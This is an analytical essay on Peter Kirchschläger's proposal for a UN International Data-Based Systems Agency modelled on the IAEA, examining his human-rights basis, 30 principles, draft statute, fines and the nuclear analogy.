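# Peter Kirchschläger's proposal for an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the United Nations

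## Why Kirchschläger speaks of "data-based systems" and starts from human rights

The International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) is a proposed United Nations agency that would supervise what most people call artificial intelligence. Peter G. Kirchschläger, a professor of theological ethics in Switzerland, wants states to set it up on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies would cooperate on the technology through the IDA, which would also inspect their work and decide which products may go on sale. It would follow 30 principles that begin with respect for human rights.

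The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of reports, monitoring and inspections.

Kirchschläger, whose name is usually spelled Kirchschlaeger in his English publications, comes to the subject from theology and human rights. According to his official University of Lucerne profile, *Prof. Dr. theol. lic. phil. Peter G. Kirchschläger*, he studied theology and Jewish studies in Lucerne, Rome and Jerusalem, then philosophy, religious studies and political science in Zurich. He has held the chair of theological ethics at Lucerne and directed its Institute of Social Ethics since 2017, and has also been a visiting professor at ETH Zurich since 2023. He presides over the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology. On 18 August 2026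 Pope Leo XIV appointed him a consultor, or adviser, to the Vatican department for integral human development.

Kirchschläger set out the proposal in *Digital Transformation and Ethics* (2021), a book of 537 pages. He asks how ethics and technology affect each other and whether people can hand moral judgement over to machines. He then applies the standards of responsibility, justice and human rights to medicine, finance, automated weapons, democracy, self-driving cars and paid work, among other subjects. The last chapter covers remedies, including changes to taxes and patents, and describes the agency in about three pages, under the older abbreviation DSA. Das (2021) reviewed the book in *Digital Transformation and Ethics in the Context of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, summarising the chapters with approval and finding one drawback, the lack of an index. Das did not test the arguments,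 which need testing because the meaning of "data-based system" would determine what the agency may inspect.

### The argument for the name

Kirchschläger argues for the name most fully in two 2024 articles, *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* in *Philosophies* and *Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics* in *Asian Horizons*. He begins with a textbook definition of artificial intelligence as machines that can "think" in a human-like way and correct their own mistakes. He objects that machines imitate only some areas of human intelligence, mainly certain cognitive tasks, and that even there they can become similar to humans but never the same. He also cites the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's remark that intelligence requires more than solving a problem, because how one solves it also matters.

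Emotional and social intelligence are his main examples of what data-based systems lack. Engineers can train a care robot to cry when a patient cries, and nobody would think the robot was sad. They could also train it to slap the crying patient, and it would do that just as well. The example shows why we shouldn't mistake a display of feeling for a feeling. It doesn't show that no machine could ever feel anything, since an actor can also cry or slap on instruction and still has feelings.

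Most of the argument concerns morality. Kirchschläger lists the capacities that he thinks morality requires and denies machines each of them:

- Conscience brings together what duty requires and what a person experiences in one particular situation, with particular people.
- Freedom makes it possible to choose the good or refuse it. Machines lack it because humans design and build them. Even a self-learning machine goes back to a first line of code that a human wrote, as Kirchschläger puts it in *Ethische KI?* (2022), an article in German.
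- Responsibility presupposes freedom, so a machine without freedom cannot bear it.
- Autonomy, in the sense he takes from Immanuel Kant, means recognising moral rules for oneself and acting on them. A rule passes as moral only if all people, as free and equal persons, could agree to it.
- Vulnerability is the capacity to be hurt, and to know it.

Kirchschläger gives the example of a self-driving car whose only task is to get from A to B as fast as possible. The car may set itself rules that save time by harming people and nature, and it cannot recognize that those rules are illegitimate. A human driver can, even one who speeds anyway. Kirchschläger grants that a system can learn and follow rules such as respect for human dignity or the ban on lying, but it would follow unethical rules in the same way. He therefore rejects the term "ethical" data-based systems and speaks of data-based systems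 "with ethics", where humans supply the rules and are responsible for the results.

The premise about freedom looks like the weakest. People also start with genes, a language and an early upbringing that they get from others, and few philosophers would conclude from that alone that people are unfree. The car example mostly illustrates a badly chosen goal, which an engineer could correct by adding safety to it. That leaves the claim about knowledge. Even if a system applied Kant's test to a new case and gave sound reasons for its answer, Kirchschläger would still hold that it does not know the rule to be right. It is hard to see what behaviour could count against this claim, which makes it difficult to refute but also difficult to confirm.

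He concludes that responsibility stays with humans and that the name should describe what the systems do, which is generate, collect and evaluate data, and use it to perceive, predict and decide. He also expects the plainer name to draw attention to typical faults, such as biased data, opaque processing and the confusion of correlation with causation. He gave newspaper readers a shorter version in *They are data-based systems, not artificial intelligence!* (2023), where he argues that machines process a lot of data quickly but have no emotional or social intelligence and no moral capability.

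In an endorsement printed at the front of the 2021 book, Michael Kirby, a former judge of the High Court of Australia, gives what may be the best reason for the change of term. He argues that using the term "artificial intelligence" means assuming that machines might think intelligently and morally, when whether they can is disputed.

### Does the name fit?

The boundary of the term "data-based systems" is unclear. If a system must do everything on Kirchschläger's list, an ordinary database such as a library catalogue does not qualify, because it stores and retrieves records but does not perceive or predict anything. But he also describes data-based systems as relying exclusively on data in all their processes, and a catalogue fits that description. Even the strict reading includes some unexpected systems, such as a weather service's program that reads its instruments, forecasts a storm and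 sends out the warning by itself. "Artificial intelligence" is also imprecise, as Kirchschläger says, so the new name is no worse in this respect. A regulator with power over market approval would still need a narrower legal definition than either name provides.

The term "data-based systems" technically fits programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves (self-play), but it explains less about them than it seems to. These programs need the rules of the game but no records of human games. Kirchschläger's definition includes the generation of data, so the games they play against themselves count. However, the rules and the reward for winning largely determine what data the program produces.

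Machine-checked proofs are hard to reconcile with Kirchschläger's statement in *Asian Horizons* that data-based systems rely on data without a theory and accept a solution without asking why. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved Problem 6 of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which only a handful of the human contestants managed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof was trained on data, but its proof is correct because each step follows from earlier ones. In mathematics a proof is the answer to "why", so Kirchschläger's statement no longer holds as a general description.

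Such results don't affect Kirchschläger's argument about moral capacity. He even expected something of the kind. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and the other way round. Kirchschläger adapts it to argue that data-based systems can solve problems that people cannot, but these systems remain incapable of ethics, which people can manage. The results do bear on Misselhorn's remark about how one solves a problem, because a chain of reasons that anyone can check line by line is a good candidate for the right kind of "how". Kirchschläger could reply that the computer checks the finished proof and not the thinking that led to it. That seems fair, but it leaves him with a much narrower objection to the word "intelligence" than he started with.

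The claim about the name and the claim about moral agency are independent, although he presents them as one argument. The name "data-based systems" describes only what the systems run on, so someone could adopt it and still believe that such a system might one day be a moral agent, or keep saying "artificial intelligence" while denying machines any moral agency. The case for regulation, including a new agency, needs neither claim, because people who build and sell a dangerous product should answer for it whether or not it has an inner life.

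### Human rights-based data-based systems

If humans are responsible, they need a standard to judge by, and Kirchschläger's is human rights. He calls systems that meet it human rights-based data-based systems (HRBDS). In the *Philosophies* article, this means that people must respect and help realise human rights when they design, develop, produce, distribute and use a system, and must not use it where it would violate those rights. The approach includes precaution, stronger application of existing human rights instruments to these systems, and support for algorithms that advance human rights.

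Kirchschläger starts from human rights because they set a minimum. They protect what people need to survive and to live with dignity, and leave the rest to individual choice. *Ethische KI?* sets out how he grounds them in vulnerability. A healthy person knows that she may fall ill tomorrow. Realising this makes her aware of herself as the subject of her own life, and she sees that everyone else is the subject of theirs and just as vulnerable. Because nobody knows whether or when they will be harmed, Kirchschläger argues that the most reasonable and advantageous course is for people to grant themselves and everyone else protection, along with the duties that go with it.

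The final step relies on prudence, which may not be enough to support it. A ruler with guards and good doctors is vulnerable too, but he might still calculate that he gains more by withholding rights than by granting them. The argument is stronger if one adds that equal vulnerability gives people an equal moral claim, which does not depend on anyone's advantage.

Human rights are universal, meaning that every human holds them everywhere and always. They are inalienable, so nobody can lose them, give them away or sell them. They are also indivisible, which for Kirchschläger means that people must realise each right as fully as possible while also realising all the others as fully as possible.

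He concludes that people may not sell their personal data, because privacy and data protection are human rights and human rights are inalienable. Neither companies nor states, in his view, should offer to buy it. He asks whether anyone would sell a love letter, the family's dinner conversation or their children's habits to the state or a corporation. He takes this as an argument against data ownership in general. His business example is video-conferencing. He accuses existing providers, including Zoom, of collecting users' data and selling it to third parties, and says that a profitable service must be possible without this.

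Kirchschläger wants purpose-bound use of data instead of a market in data. For example, a patient tells her doctor very personal things so that the doctor can treat her. The doctor may keep the file for that purpose but may not sell it, and nobody offers the patient better treatment in return for permission to sell. Fully anonymised data may go to research if the patient gives informed consent. A car's users could share data to run automated traffic on the same terms, without the option of selling it for a discount.

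The doctor's surgery is a good model, but the inference from inalienability has a gap. Selling something that a right protects does not always mean selling the right itself. Property is also a human right, and people sell property without losing the right to own it. They may sell their labour but not themselves. A writer can publish her love letters for money and keep her right to privacy in everything else. Kirchschläger therefore needs a further premise, that selling personal data is more like selling oneself than like selling an hour's work. His insistence that privacy must hold for all humans, not just one group, could support this premise, because in a free market for data the people most likely to sell would be those who need the money. This concern supports strict limits on the trade, but it is less clear that it supports a ban on every sale.

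His discussion of automated driving shows how the minimum takes priority over other goods. If a feature of an automated car violates a human right, no added comfort can make up for it. A manufacturer may price a luxury that has no bearing on human rights so that only a few can buy it, without this being unjust distribution. Safety does bear on human rights, so a manufacturer may not reserve it for those who can pay. Comfort and mobility are therefore negotiable only once the minimum is in place for everyone.

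### Rights or risk

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Kirchschläger criticises the European Union's AI Act for taking this approach, though he also counts it among the laws that take human rights as a basis. In the *Philosophies* article, he argues that one can identify precisely whether a right is respected or violated, both before and after the fact, and that rights are binding immediately. Assessing risk, by contrast, takes time and leaves room for interpretation, which may weaken legal protection. He sees the greatest danger where companies rate the risks of the systems they provide, since they have an interest in a low rating. In the 2021 book, he compares asking technology companies how states should regulate them to a teacher catching pupils cheating and then asking them how to supervise the next exam.

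The conflict of interest is real, and it arises whenever companies rate themselves. A company has the same motive to be generous whether it rates its risks or its respect for human rights, and an independent body could rate risks honestly. So this part of the case supports outside assessment under either approach.

The claim to precision is also too strong. Before a system goes on sale, an assessor usually cannot observe a violation and has to estimate how likely one is. Kirchschläger's own definition of HRBDS includes precaution, which is a way of acting on uncertain harm. A rights-based approach does, however, limit what the estimate can justify. If a hiring program discriminates against a small number of applicants but saves employers a lot of money, a regulator who only compares harms with benefits might allow it. A regulator who starts from rights has to require a remedy, however large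 the savings.

But rights can also conflict with one another, and someone still has to weigh them. The University of Lucerne lists a 2016 article by Kirchschläger on censorship against racism and freedom of information on the internet, whose title calls the two a field of tension. Automated driving is another example. In *Ethische KI?* he expects it to reduce accidents, which protects life, but objects that existing models depend on collecting data in ways that violate privacy. Privacy conflicts here with the protection of life rather than with comfort.

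His answer is indivisibility, which rules out dropping one right for the sake of another and requires designers to look for a system that respects both. For the cars he has a plausible design, in which vehicles would exchange data only for traffic safety. Where no such design exists, indivisibility does not help much. A filter that removes more racist abuse may also remove more legitimate speech, and the instruction to realise both rights as fully as possible does not determine how strict the filter should be. Human rights law usually handles such conflicts with a test of whether a restriction on a right is necessary and proportionate, which is a form of weighing.

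Kirchschläger could also draw on *epikeia*, which he discusses in *Asian Horizons* but does not use at this point. *Epikeia* is Aristotle's virtue of correcting a law where its general wording fails a particular case, and it includes the ability to recognise which of several norms is most urgent. An assessor could use it to decide how to proceed when rights conflict. But Kirchschläger would then have to give up the claim that one can identify violations precisely in advance, because *epikeia* is judgement about the concrete case, and he holds that only humans can exercise it. An agency that applied HRBDS would have to employ people to make such judgements, and companies and states would want to know who they were and how to contest their decisions.

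## What the agency could do and how it would be run

Kirchschläger proposes 30 principles for the agency and a draft statute that determines who would apply them. His 2021 book already contained the principles, since Michael Kirby mentions them in his endorsement. Two nearly identical full versions from 2024 appear in the *Philosophies* article, where Kirchschläger comments on each principle, and in an appendix headed *The 30 IDA-Principles*.

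### The 30 principles

Principles 1 and 2 set the aims. The first repeats the human rights standard of HRBDS, and the second requires data-based systems to serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate that UN members adopted in 2015. Taken literally, the second principle would be hard for a chess program to meet, even though the program violates nobody's rights. Kirchschläger accepts that a luxury feature in a car can be neutral towards human rights, so he presumably means "serve" less strictly than the wording suggests.

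Principles 3 to 14 concern how the systems work, and half of them are about transparency. People must have access to a system's inner workings, be able to identify each step, and be able to get an explanation they can understand and act on. Auditors must be able to establish who is responsible for a mistake. It must also be possible to tell causes from correlations. In Kirchschläger's example, children eat more ice cream and have more car accidents in the same summer month, but the ice cream doesn't cause the accidents. He wants all this so that humans can bear responsibility, which he thinks machines cannot do. He does not think transparency is enough, because doing something illegitimate openly doesn't make it legitimate.

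The rest of this group requires systems to be predictable and "decidable", to adapt to humans, and not to manipulate them. Kirchschläger uses "decidable" to mean that the system can take decisions and that people can follow how it reached them. In computer science, the word describes a question that some program can always answer correctly with yes or no. Someone must evaluate each system regularly and publish the results. Each system also needs an "emergency button" for humans and an "ethics black box" that lets them review its decisions afterwards.

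Principles 15 to 17 require national authorities to approve systems in advance, much as they approve medicines. The authorities must also approve research and development projects in advance, and these projects must follow the principles too. The requirement applies regardless of size or danger, so a student training a small model for a thesis would need a permit, just as a large company would.

Principles 18 to 24 are bans, the first of which covers lethal automated weapons. Kirchschläger argues that such weapons cannot distinguish combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate, and that they confuse the chain of command by combining the roles of soldier and commander. He also expects them to lead to more wars, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political opposition to fighting. Better engineering might enable the weapons to distinguish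 combatants from civilians, but it would strengthen the argument that they make war more likely.

The next bans cover surveillance that violates human rights, social scoring (rating people on their conduct) by states or companies, and systems that manipulate democracy. Principle 22 bans systems that support or reinforce dictatorships. Someone would have to decide which member states are dictatorships, and those states would also vote on the agency's leaders, because the UN General Assembly would elect them and every state has one vote there. The last two bans concern "super-data-based systems".

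Principles 25 to 27 require developers to build the preceding principles into their systems, and require everyone from designers to users to be accountable and to know some applied ethics. Kirchschläger's comments refer to professionals, so he probably doesn't mean every ordinary user. In December 2021 Aaron Butler, a researcher at his institute, defended the training requirement at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. According to the transcript, IGF's *Launch / Award Event #55 "Human Rights-Based Data-Based Systems"* (2021), his example was American software that predicts whether former prisoners will return to prison. He said it rated African-Americans and Latinos as more likely to return because of their group.

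Under principles 28 to 30, nobody may pick and choose among the principles, only humans may change them, and every change must serve human rights and the development goals. The proposal leaves open which humans may change them and by what majority.

### Full predictability

Principle 9 is more demanding than it first appears, because Kirchschläger says in his comment on it that self-learning systems should have "full predictability". He argues that people can take responsibility for a machine only if they know what will happen when they use it and when they don't. He asks whether anyone would board an aircraft without knowing that it could normally fly.

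The aircraft example supports a weaker demand. Passengers board without knowing how the plane will move in each gust of wind, because they know from a good safety record that it will very probably land safely.

Full predictability might mean that the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can usually arrange this for a system that has stopped learning by fixing its settings and removing random choices. It is much harder if the system keeps learning after it is sold, because the system keeps changing. If full predictability instead means that people must know every output in advance, it defeats the purpose of many systems. Someone who could predict each move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program and would hardly need it.

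A more workable version would apply to the limits of a system's behaviour. An insulin pump could learn a patient's needs, so that nobody could predict its next dose exactly, while a separate fixed control capped how much it could give per hour. The doctor could then take responsibility for the pump without being able to predict each dose.

Kirchschläger would probably have to accept something like this. In *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of "AI"* (2025), he praises systems that help design drugs from protein structures or classify tumours more precisely. Such systems learn from data, and their developers cannot foresee every result. He also lists unpredictability as one of the main weaknesses of data-based systems. A strict reading of Principle 9 would therefore ban much of what he wants the agency to promote.

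### The ban on steps towards a "singularity"

Principle 24 forbids "super-data-based systems" and the "singularity", and principle 23 forbids any system "blazing the trail" for them. Kirchschläger defines neither term. Other writers mostly use "singularity" to mean a point when machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer follow or control them. His comments fit this meaning, because he regards super-data-based systems and the singularity as existential threats and wants to stop progress towards them while humans are still in control.

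It makes sense to ban the steps as well as the result, because a ban that took effect only after humans had lost control would be useless. But the steps are hard to recognise. A better training method or a program that finds errors in other programs might bring such a system closer, and its makers may not know whether it does. If only deliberate steps count, a company can deny the intention, but counting every contribution would ban a large part of computer science and conflict with principle 15, under which authorities should help to make data-based systems "more effective".

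The agency would need a test that a company could apply to itself before asking for permission. The test could be based on the computing power used in training, or on whether a system can carry out research on data-based systems without human help. No such threshold exists at present, and people would disagree about where to set either one.

### The draft statute

A UN resolution would create the agency and adopt its statute. The agency would have international legal personality, so it could make agreements in its own name with states and other international organisations. It would report regularly to the General Assembly and, if necessary, to the Security Council.

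States, companies and other non-state actors would all join by ratifying the statute. Kirchschläger gives the economic power of technology companies as one reason for admitting them. Admitting companies would be unusual, since treaties normally have only states and international organisations as parties. The draft statute doesn't make clear what would happen to a company that didn't ratify. The agency might have no power over it, or the state where it is based might have to impose the rules through national law.

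According to the IGF transcript, a participant at the 2021 session doubted that a body under the UN could issue binding rules. Evelyne Tauchnitz, also from Kirchschläger's institute, replied that the two human rights covenants of 1966 are already binding treaty law. That is true for the states that have ratified them, but it doesn't explain how a new agency could bind a company or a state that has stayed out.

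The agency's powers would cover the whole life of a data-based system. It could permit or prohibit research and development projects, examine design and production, and decide whether to approve systems for the market. Once a system was in use, the agency could demand reports and operating records. It could send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves data-based systems. It would also serve as a platform for technical cooperation.

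If a member broke the rules and failed to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could withdraw assistance, impose a fine and suspend the member's rights. It could also call for the system to be disconnected and deactivated. Kirchschläger does not specify who would have to disconnect it.

UN member states would negotiate binding instruments under the agency's auspices. A state, a civil society organisation or the agency itself could start the usual treaty process. The proposal does not mention companies here. In an emergency affecting human rights, peace or sustainability, the agency could act by itself, but it is unclear what this means. The agency can also start a treaty in ordinary times, so the emergency route adds something only if it is faster or lets the agency conclude an instrument without the states. States would be unlikely to accept an agency that could write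 binding law for them, especially when nobody has settled who declares the emergency.

Recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct would not be binding. Kirchschläger wants them mainly for new technologies, where they could help prepare for later treaties. Each would have a group of independent experts to advise members and review their reports. The agency would also comment on existing national and regional rules and promote them as good practice elsewhere.

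### Who elects whom

The General Assembly would choose most of the leading figures, directly or by confirming them.

| Body | Task | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Director General | Executive power | General Assembly elects |
| Board | Strategy | General Assembly elects |
| Secretariat | Carrying out decisions | Director General elects, Board confirms |
| Tripartite Council (states, private sector, civil society) | Advice to the Director General and Board | General Assembly confirms |
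| UN Council (UN Secretariat and all UN agencies) | Cooperation with the Director General and Board | Members belong by virtue of their office |
| Enforcement committees | Checking and enforcing binding instruments | General Assembly elects |
| Advisory groups | Advice on non-binding instruments | General Assembly elects |
| Inspectors | Monitoring | Director General and the relevant enforcement committee appoint |

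Companies could be members and pay fines but would have no vote on who runs the agency, because only states vote in the General Assembly. Their only formal role is on the Tripartite Council, which just gives advice. There are good reasons not to let companies elect their own supervisors, but without a vote it is hard to see what they would gain by ratifying. The draft also leaves unclear whether the council has three members in total or three from each group, and who nominates them.

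### An invented case

Suppose a company called Nordlicht wants to develop a system that analyzes emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. The company, events and figures are invented. In this example, the agency gives the approvals rather than a national authority.

Nordlicht submits a digital application before it starts work. Software checks the project against the 30 principles and the legal requirements, and flags that nearly all the training recordings come from native speakers. The agency's staff read the assessment, ask for more varied recordings and then permit the project. Two years later Nordlicht applies for market approval, which the agency grants after Nordlicht shows that a dispatcher can overrule any ranking and that the system records how it reached each one.

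Nordlicht then reports to an enforcement committee every year. Its third report contains nothing unusual, but inspectors visit and ask for the operating records. They find that the system has ranked callers with strong accents too low since an update. The committee tells Nordlicht to correct this within 60 days. Nordlicht does nothing, so the committee reports it to the UN's member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The committee also fines Nordlicht and suspends its membership rights, and the agency calls for the system to be disconnected.

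The case shows two weaknesses in the procedure. First, the system keeps running for the 60 days, because the draft allows a call to disconnect it only if the fault is not corrected, and does not provide for a temporary stop. Second, a caller who waited too long for an ambulance cannot complain to the agency, which learns of the harm only through reports, visits and inspections.

The software's role at the start also needs more justification than Kirchschläger gives. He argues that if data-based systems can identify malignant tumours on a screen, they must also be able to identify racist or sexist apps. But a pathologist can usually settle whether a tumour is malignant by examining the tissue, so developers have many settled cases to train on. People often disagree about whether an app is sexist, and on Kirchschläger's own view, deciding takes moral judgement, which machines lack. He leaves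 the final decision to humans, but that only helps if they have the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

### Why the base of the fine matters

Kirchschläger proposes fining companies a percentage of their profit before tax but does not specify the percentage. The EU AI Act bases its maximum fines on worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million for forbidden practices, and 3 per cent or €15 million for most other breaches, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

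Suppose that Nordlicht has a turnover of €900 million and that the agency's rate is 4 per cent, which is also an invented figure.

| | Profitable year | Loss-making year |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €900 million | €900 million |
| Profit before tax | €60 million | –€40 million |
| Agency's fine at 4% of profit | €2.4 million | €0 |
| Maximum under the AI Act at 3% of turnover | €27 million | €27 million |

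The agency would need a rate of 45 per cent of profit to reach €27 million in the profitable year, and no rate would raise any money in the loss-making year. Young technology companies often run at a loss for years while they spend heavily on research. A corporate group may also be able to move profits to another subsidiary. Turnover would be a better base, perhaps with a fixed minimum.

States would pay fines set as a percentage of their annual budget, so a fine could be too large for the breach. At the same 4 per cent, a state with a budget of €100 billion would owe €4 billion, even if the breach concerned a single system in one ministry. The draft doesn't exclude a lower rate for states, but it has no rule linking the fine to the seriousness of the breach.

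### Where the draft is unsettled

The most important contradiction is over who approves products and research. Principles 15 and 16 give both decisions to national authorities, while the list of powers gives them to the agency. If a national authority approved Nordlicht's system and the agency refused it, no rule would settle which decision counts. Kirchschläger describes the agency's purpose partly as supporting national authorities. In 2025 he wrote of an approval process "orchestrated by IDA", which could mean that national authorities approve products under a common procedure. This would be more workable, but the agency would then not need its own right to decide on market access.

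The rules on inspection also conflict. The agency may apply safeguards to a member's activities at that member's request, yet its inspectors may go anywhere at any time. Inspections could be limited to members that have asked for safeguards, but then a company with something to hide would not ask. Ratification could instead count as the request, but then the clause about requests would add nothing for members. Unlimited access also endangers the rights that the agency should protect. Nordlicht's records include frightened people's descriptions of their illnesses, and the draft has no rule on what inspectors may copy or how long they may keep it.

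The draft includes no budget. Its only provision for financing is an international fund, paid for by states and non-state actors, that would invest in ventures whose rights-based systems would help the agency in its work. The fund would pay for software but not for inspectors, and companies could end up helping to finance the programs that assess their own applications. The draft also has no rule on who receives the fines.

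The proposal also omits voting rules, the size of the Board, terms of office and any procedure for removing a Director General. An enforcement committee would judge the reports, help appoint the inspectors and set the fine, and the proposal gives Nordlicht no way to appeal. The lack of an appeal is awkward for an agency founded on human rights, which include the right to a hearing before an independent tribunal.

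Kirchschläger's other accounts of the agency add little on these points. The IGF's summary of the 2021 book's pages on the agency covers its aims and models, but not funding, voting or appeals. The 2025 article summarises the agency's functions and adds that the approval process should work preventively, because companies won't design products they know will fail. His example is an app that sexualises pictures of children.

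Kirchschläger's *Steps Towards "Responsible" and Human-Centered "AI"* (2026) explicitly extends market approval to "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models. This makes the comparison with medicines harder to apply. A manufacturer tests a medicine for a stated illness at a stated dose, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes that its developer never tested. The developer may also change the model every few weeks, and Kirchschläger does not say whether each new version would need new approval.

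## The argument for copying the nuclear agency, and the objections

Kirchschläger could repair most of the gaps in his draft if the basic idea is sound. Kirchschläger defends that idea in several parts of the *Philosophies* article, and his case comes down to five premises:

1. Existing governance of data-based systems fails.
2. The IAEA shows that an international agency "with teeth" works.
3. Humanity has restrained dangerous technology before.
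4. Data-based systems are easier to control than nuclear technology, because they need power and a connection and leave traces.
5. Precise regulation helps the economy grow.

Other writers object to the general idea of an "IAEA for AI", and several did so in 2023, before Kirchschläger published his draft statute. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She counts a 2024 policy brief that Kirchschläger co-wrote among those that see useful functions in the IAEA, but does not assess the IDA's design.

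### 1. Existing governance fails

Kirchschläger sorts existing efforts into three groups. He calls declarations and guidelines, such as UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, "sermons", because people don't practise them during the working week. The "locals" are laws that apply in one country or region, such as the EU AI Act. The "international players" are proposals for a world body modelled on either the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

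He then names five global threats: growing poverty and inequality through the digital divide, damage to the climate and environment, constant violations of privacy, economic and political manipulation, and dangers to health and security, from social media's effects on children to cyberattacks and military uses. To see whether existing efforts can meet these threats, he asks three questions:

- Do multinational technology companies have to change business practices that violate human rights?
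- Can anyone actually stop such practices, or such acts by states?
- Can anyone hold the states and companies accountable?

He answers no to all three questions for all three groups. This is too sweeping for the AI Act, which prohibits social scoring, for instance, and backs its rules with large fines. A company that sells in the EU has to make its product comply, and the authorities can stop and punish it if it doesn't. The Act does little for someone in Kenya who uses a system sold only there. Kirchschläger's complaint is therefore stronger when it is about the limited reach of such laws.

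Kirchschläger rejects the IPCC model because a panel of experts has no legal authority, which seems right if the aim is enforcement. His objection to the ICAO model is weaker. The ICAO sets binding standards and audits compliance, but he doubts that aviation, a self-contained industry, is comparable to a technology used across all industries. The same doubt applies to the IAEA, because nuclear power is also fairly self-contained.

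Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws a more useful distinction between a body like the ICAO and one like the IAEA. The first would certify whole jurisdictions by checking that each country's own regulator does its job, whereas the second would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. Belfield regards the difference as a matter of degree.

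The IDA should face the same three questions. The answers are yes, at least on paper, for a company that has joined, but no for a company that has stayed out along with its state. The companies and states with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Member states could put pressure on outsiders by keeping unapproved systems off their markets, but the EU already puts that kind of pressure on foreign companies. An IDA with partial membership would therefore work like a "local" body that covers more territory.

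### 2. The IAEA shows that an agency with teeth works

Much of the draft follows the IAEA Statute of 1956, in places word for word. The largest differences are the powers Kirchschläger adds.

| Subject | IAEA Statute | IDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States | States, companies and other non-state actors |
| Design | Agency examines equipment and facilities under safeguards | Agency examines design, research and development |
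| Records and reports | Agency can demand both | Agency can demand both |
| Inspectors | Access "at all times to all places and data", as needed to account for nuclear material and check compliance | The same access without that limit |
| Uncorrected breach | Agency stops assistance, calls for the return of materials, may suspend membership | Agency stops assistance, calls for disconnection, may suspend membership, imposes fines |
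| Research | Agency encourages and assists it | Agency permits or prohibits it |
| Products | No market approval | Market approval |

The draft's rules on inspection conflict because Kirchschläger keeps the inspection rights in Article XII of the Statute but drops its opening sentence, which limits them to the agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards. He also leaves out several articles that would have filled gaps in his draft, including those that divide costs among the members, forbid staff to disclose industrial secrets, and send unsettled disputes to the International Court of Justice.

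The proposal also reserves no Board seats for the leading countries, which could keep the most important ones from joining the IDA. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next Board, so the leading nuclear states can count on a place. The General Assembly would elect the whole IDA Board, and the United States or China could end up without a seat. It is hard to imagine either ratifying on those terms.

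In his comment on principle 16, Kirchschläger writes that the IAEA implements and enforces strict regulation of nuclear research. The agency's Statute does not support this. It authorises the agency to encourage research, and the agency approves a project only when a member asks for help with it. The IAEA is therefore not a precedent for licensing research, approving products, imposing fines or admitting companies.

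*The 30 IDA-Principles* justifies the first two of these powers, research permits and market approval, "in analogy" with the pharmaceutical industry rather than the IAEA. That industry is a good example of one that innovates while needing prior approval. But national authorities grant that approval, or in the EU a regional one, and no world agency decides which medicines may go on sale. The comparison therefore supports principle 15, which gives approval to national authorities, much better than it supports a global regulator. No existing agency has both the IAEA's reach and a medicines regulator's powers, as the IDA would.

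The IAEA also gets much of its strength from outside its Statute. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the political and legal commitments, and the IAEA verifies that states keep them. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, which Japan and several European states opposed during the negotiations in 1967. States could join the IAEA in 1957 without making any of these commitments. Kirchschläger puts his 30 principles into the founding statute, so he would ask states to commit to far more from the start.

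States also need a reason to accept inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes nuclear safeguards as a voluntary exchange in which states accept checks in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IDA offers technical cooperation, but companies already sell data-based systems nearly everywhere and give some away. Belfield suggests a stronger incentive, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states that comply with safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The IDA could not arrange this alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls are applied by states and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not by the IAEA.

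The IAEA's record is mixed. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) cites Iraq's covert nuclear programme, which intelligence agencies and whistleblowers helped expose in 1991, and North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. An essay in Lawfare adds that the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate have had trouble in Iran, Syria and Russia. Belfield answers that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful, and that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states accepted more intrusive ones over the following decades. This history is a good argument for an agency that starts small, but Kirchschläger wants one that starts with more powers than the IAEA has today.

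### 3. Humanity has restrained technology before

Kirchschläger gives two examples. Humanity built the atomic bomb and used it, but then "massively restricted" nuclear research and development despite great opposition. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The hole in the layer is now slowly closing.

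The ozone case is a success, but the nuclear case is more doubtful. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, the plan failed amid Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and worries about sovereignty. According to one study she reviews, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. An agency that can forbid research anywhere is closer to the body proposed in the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA.

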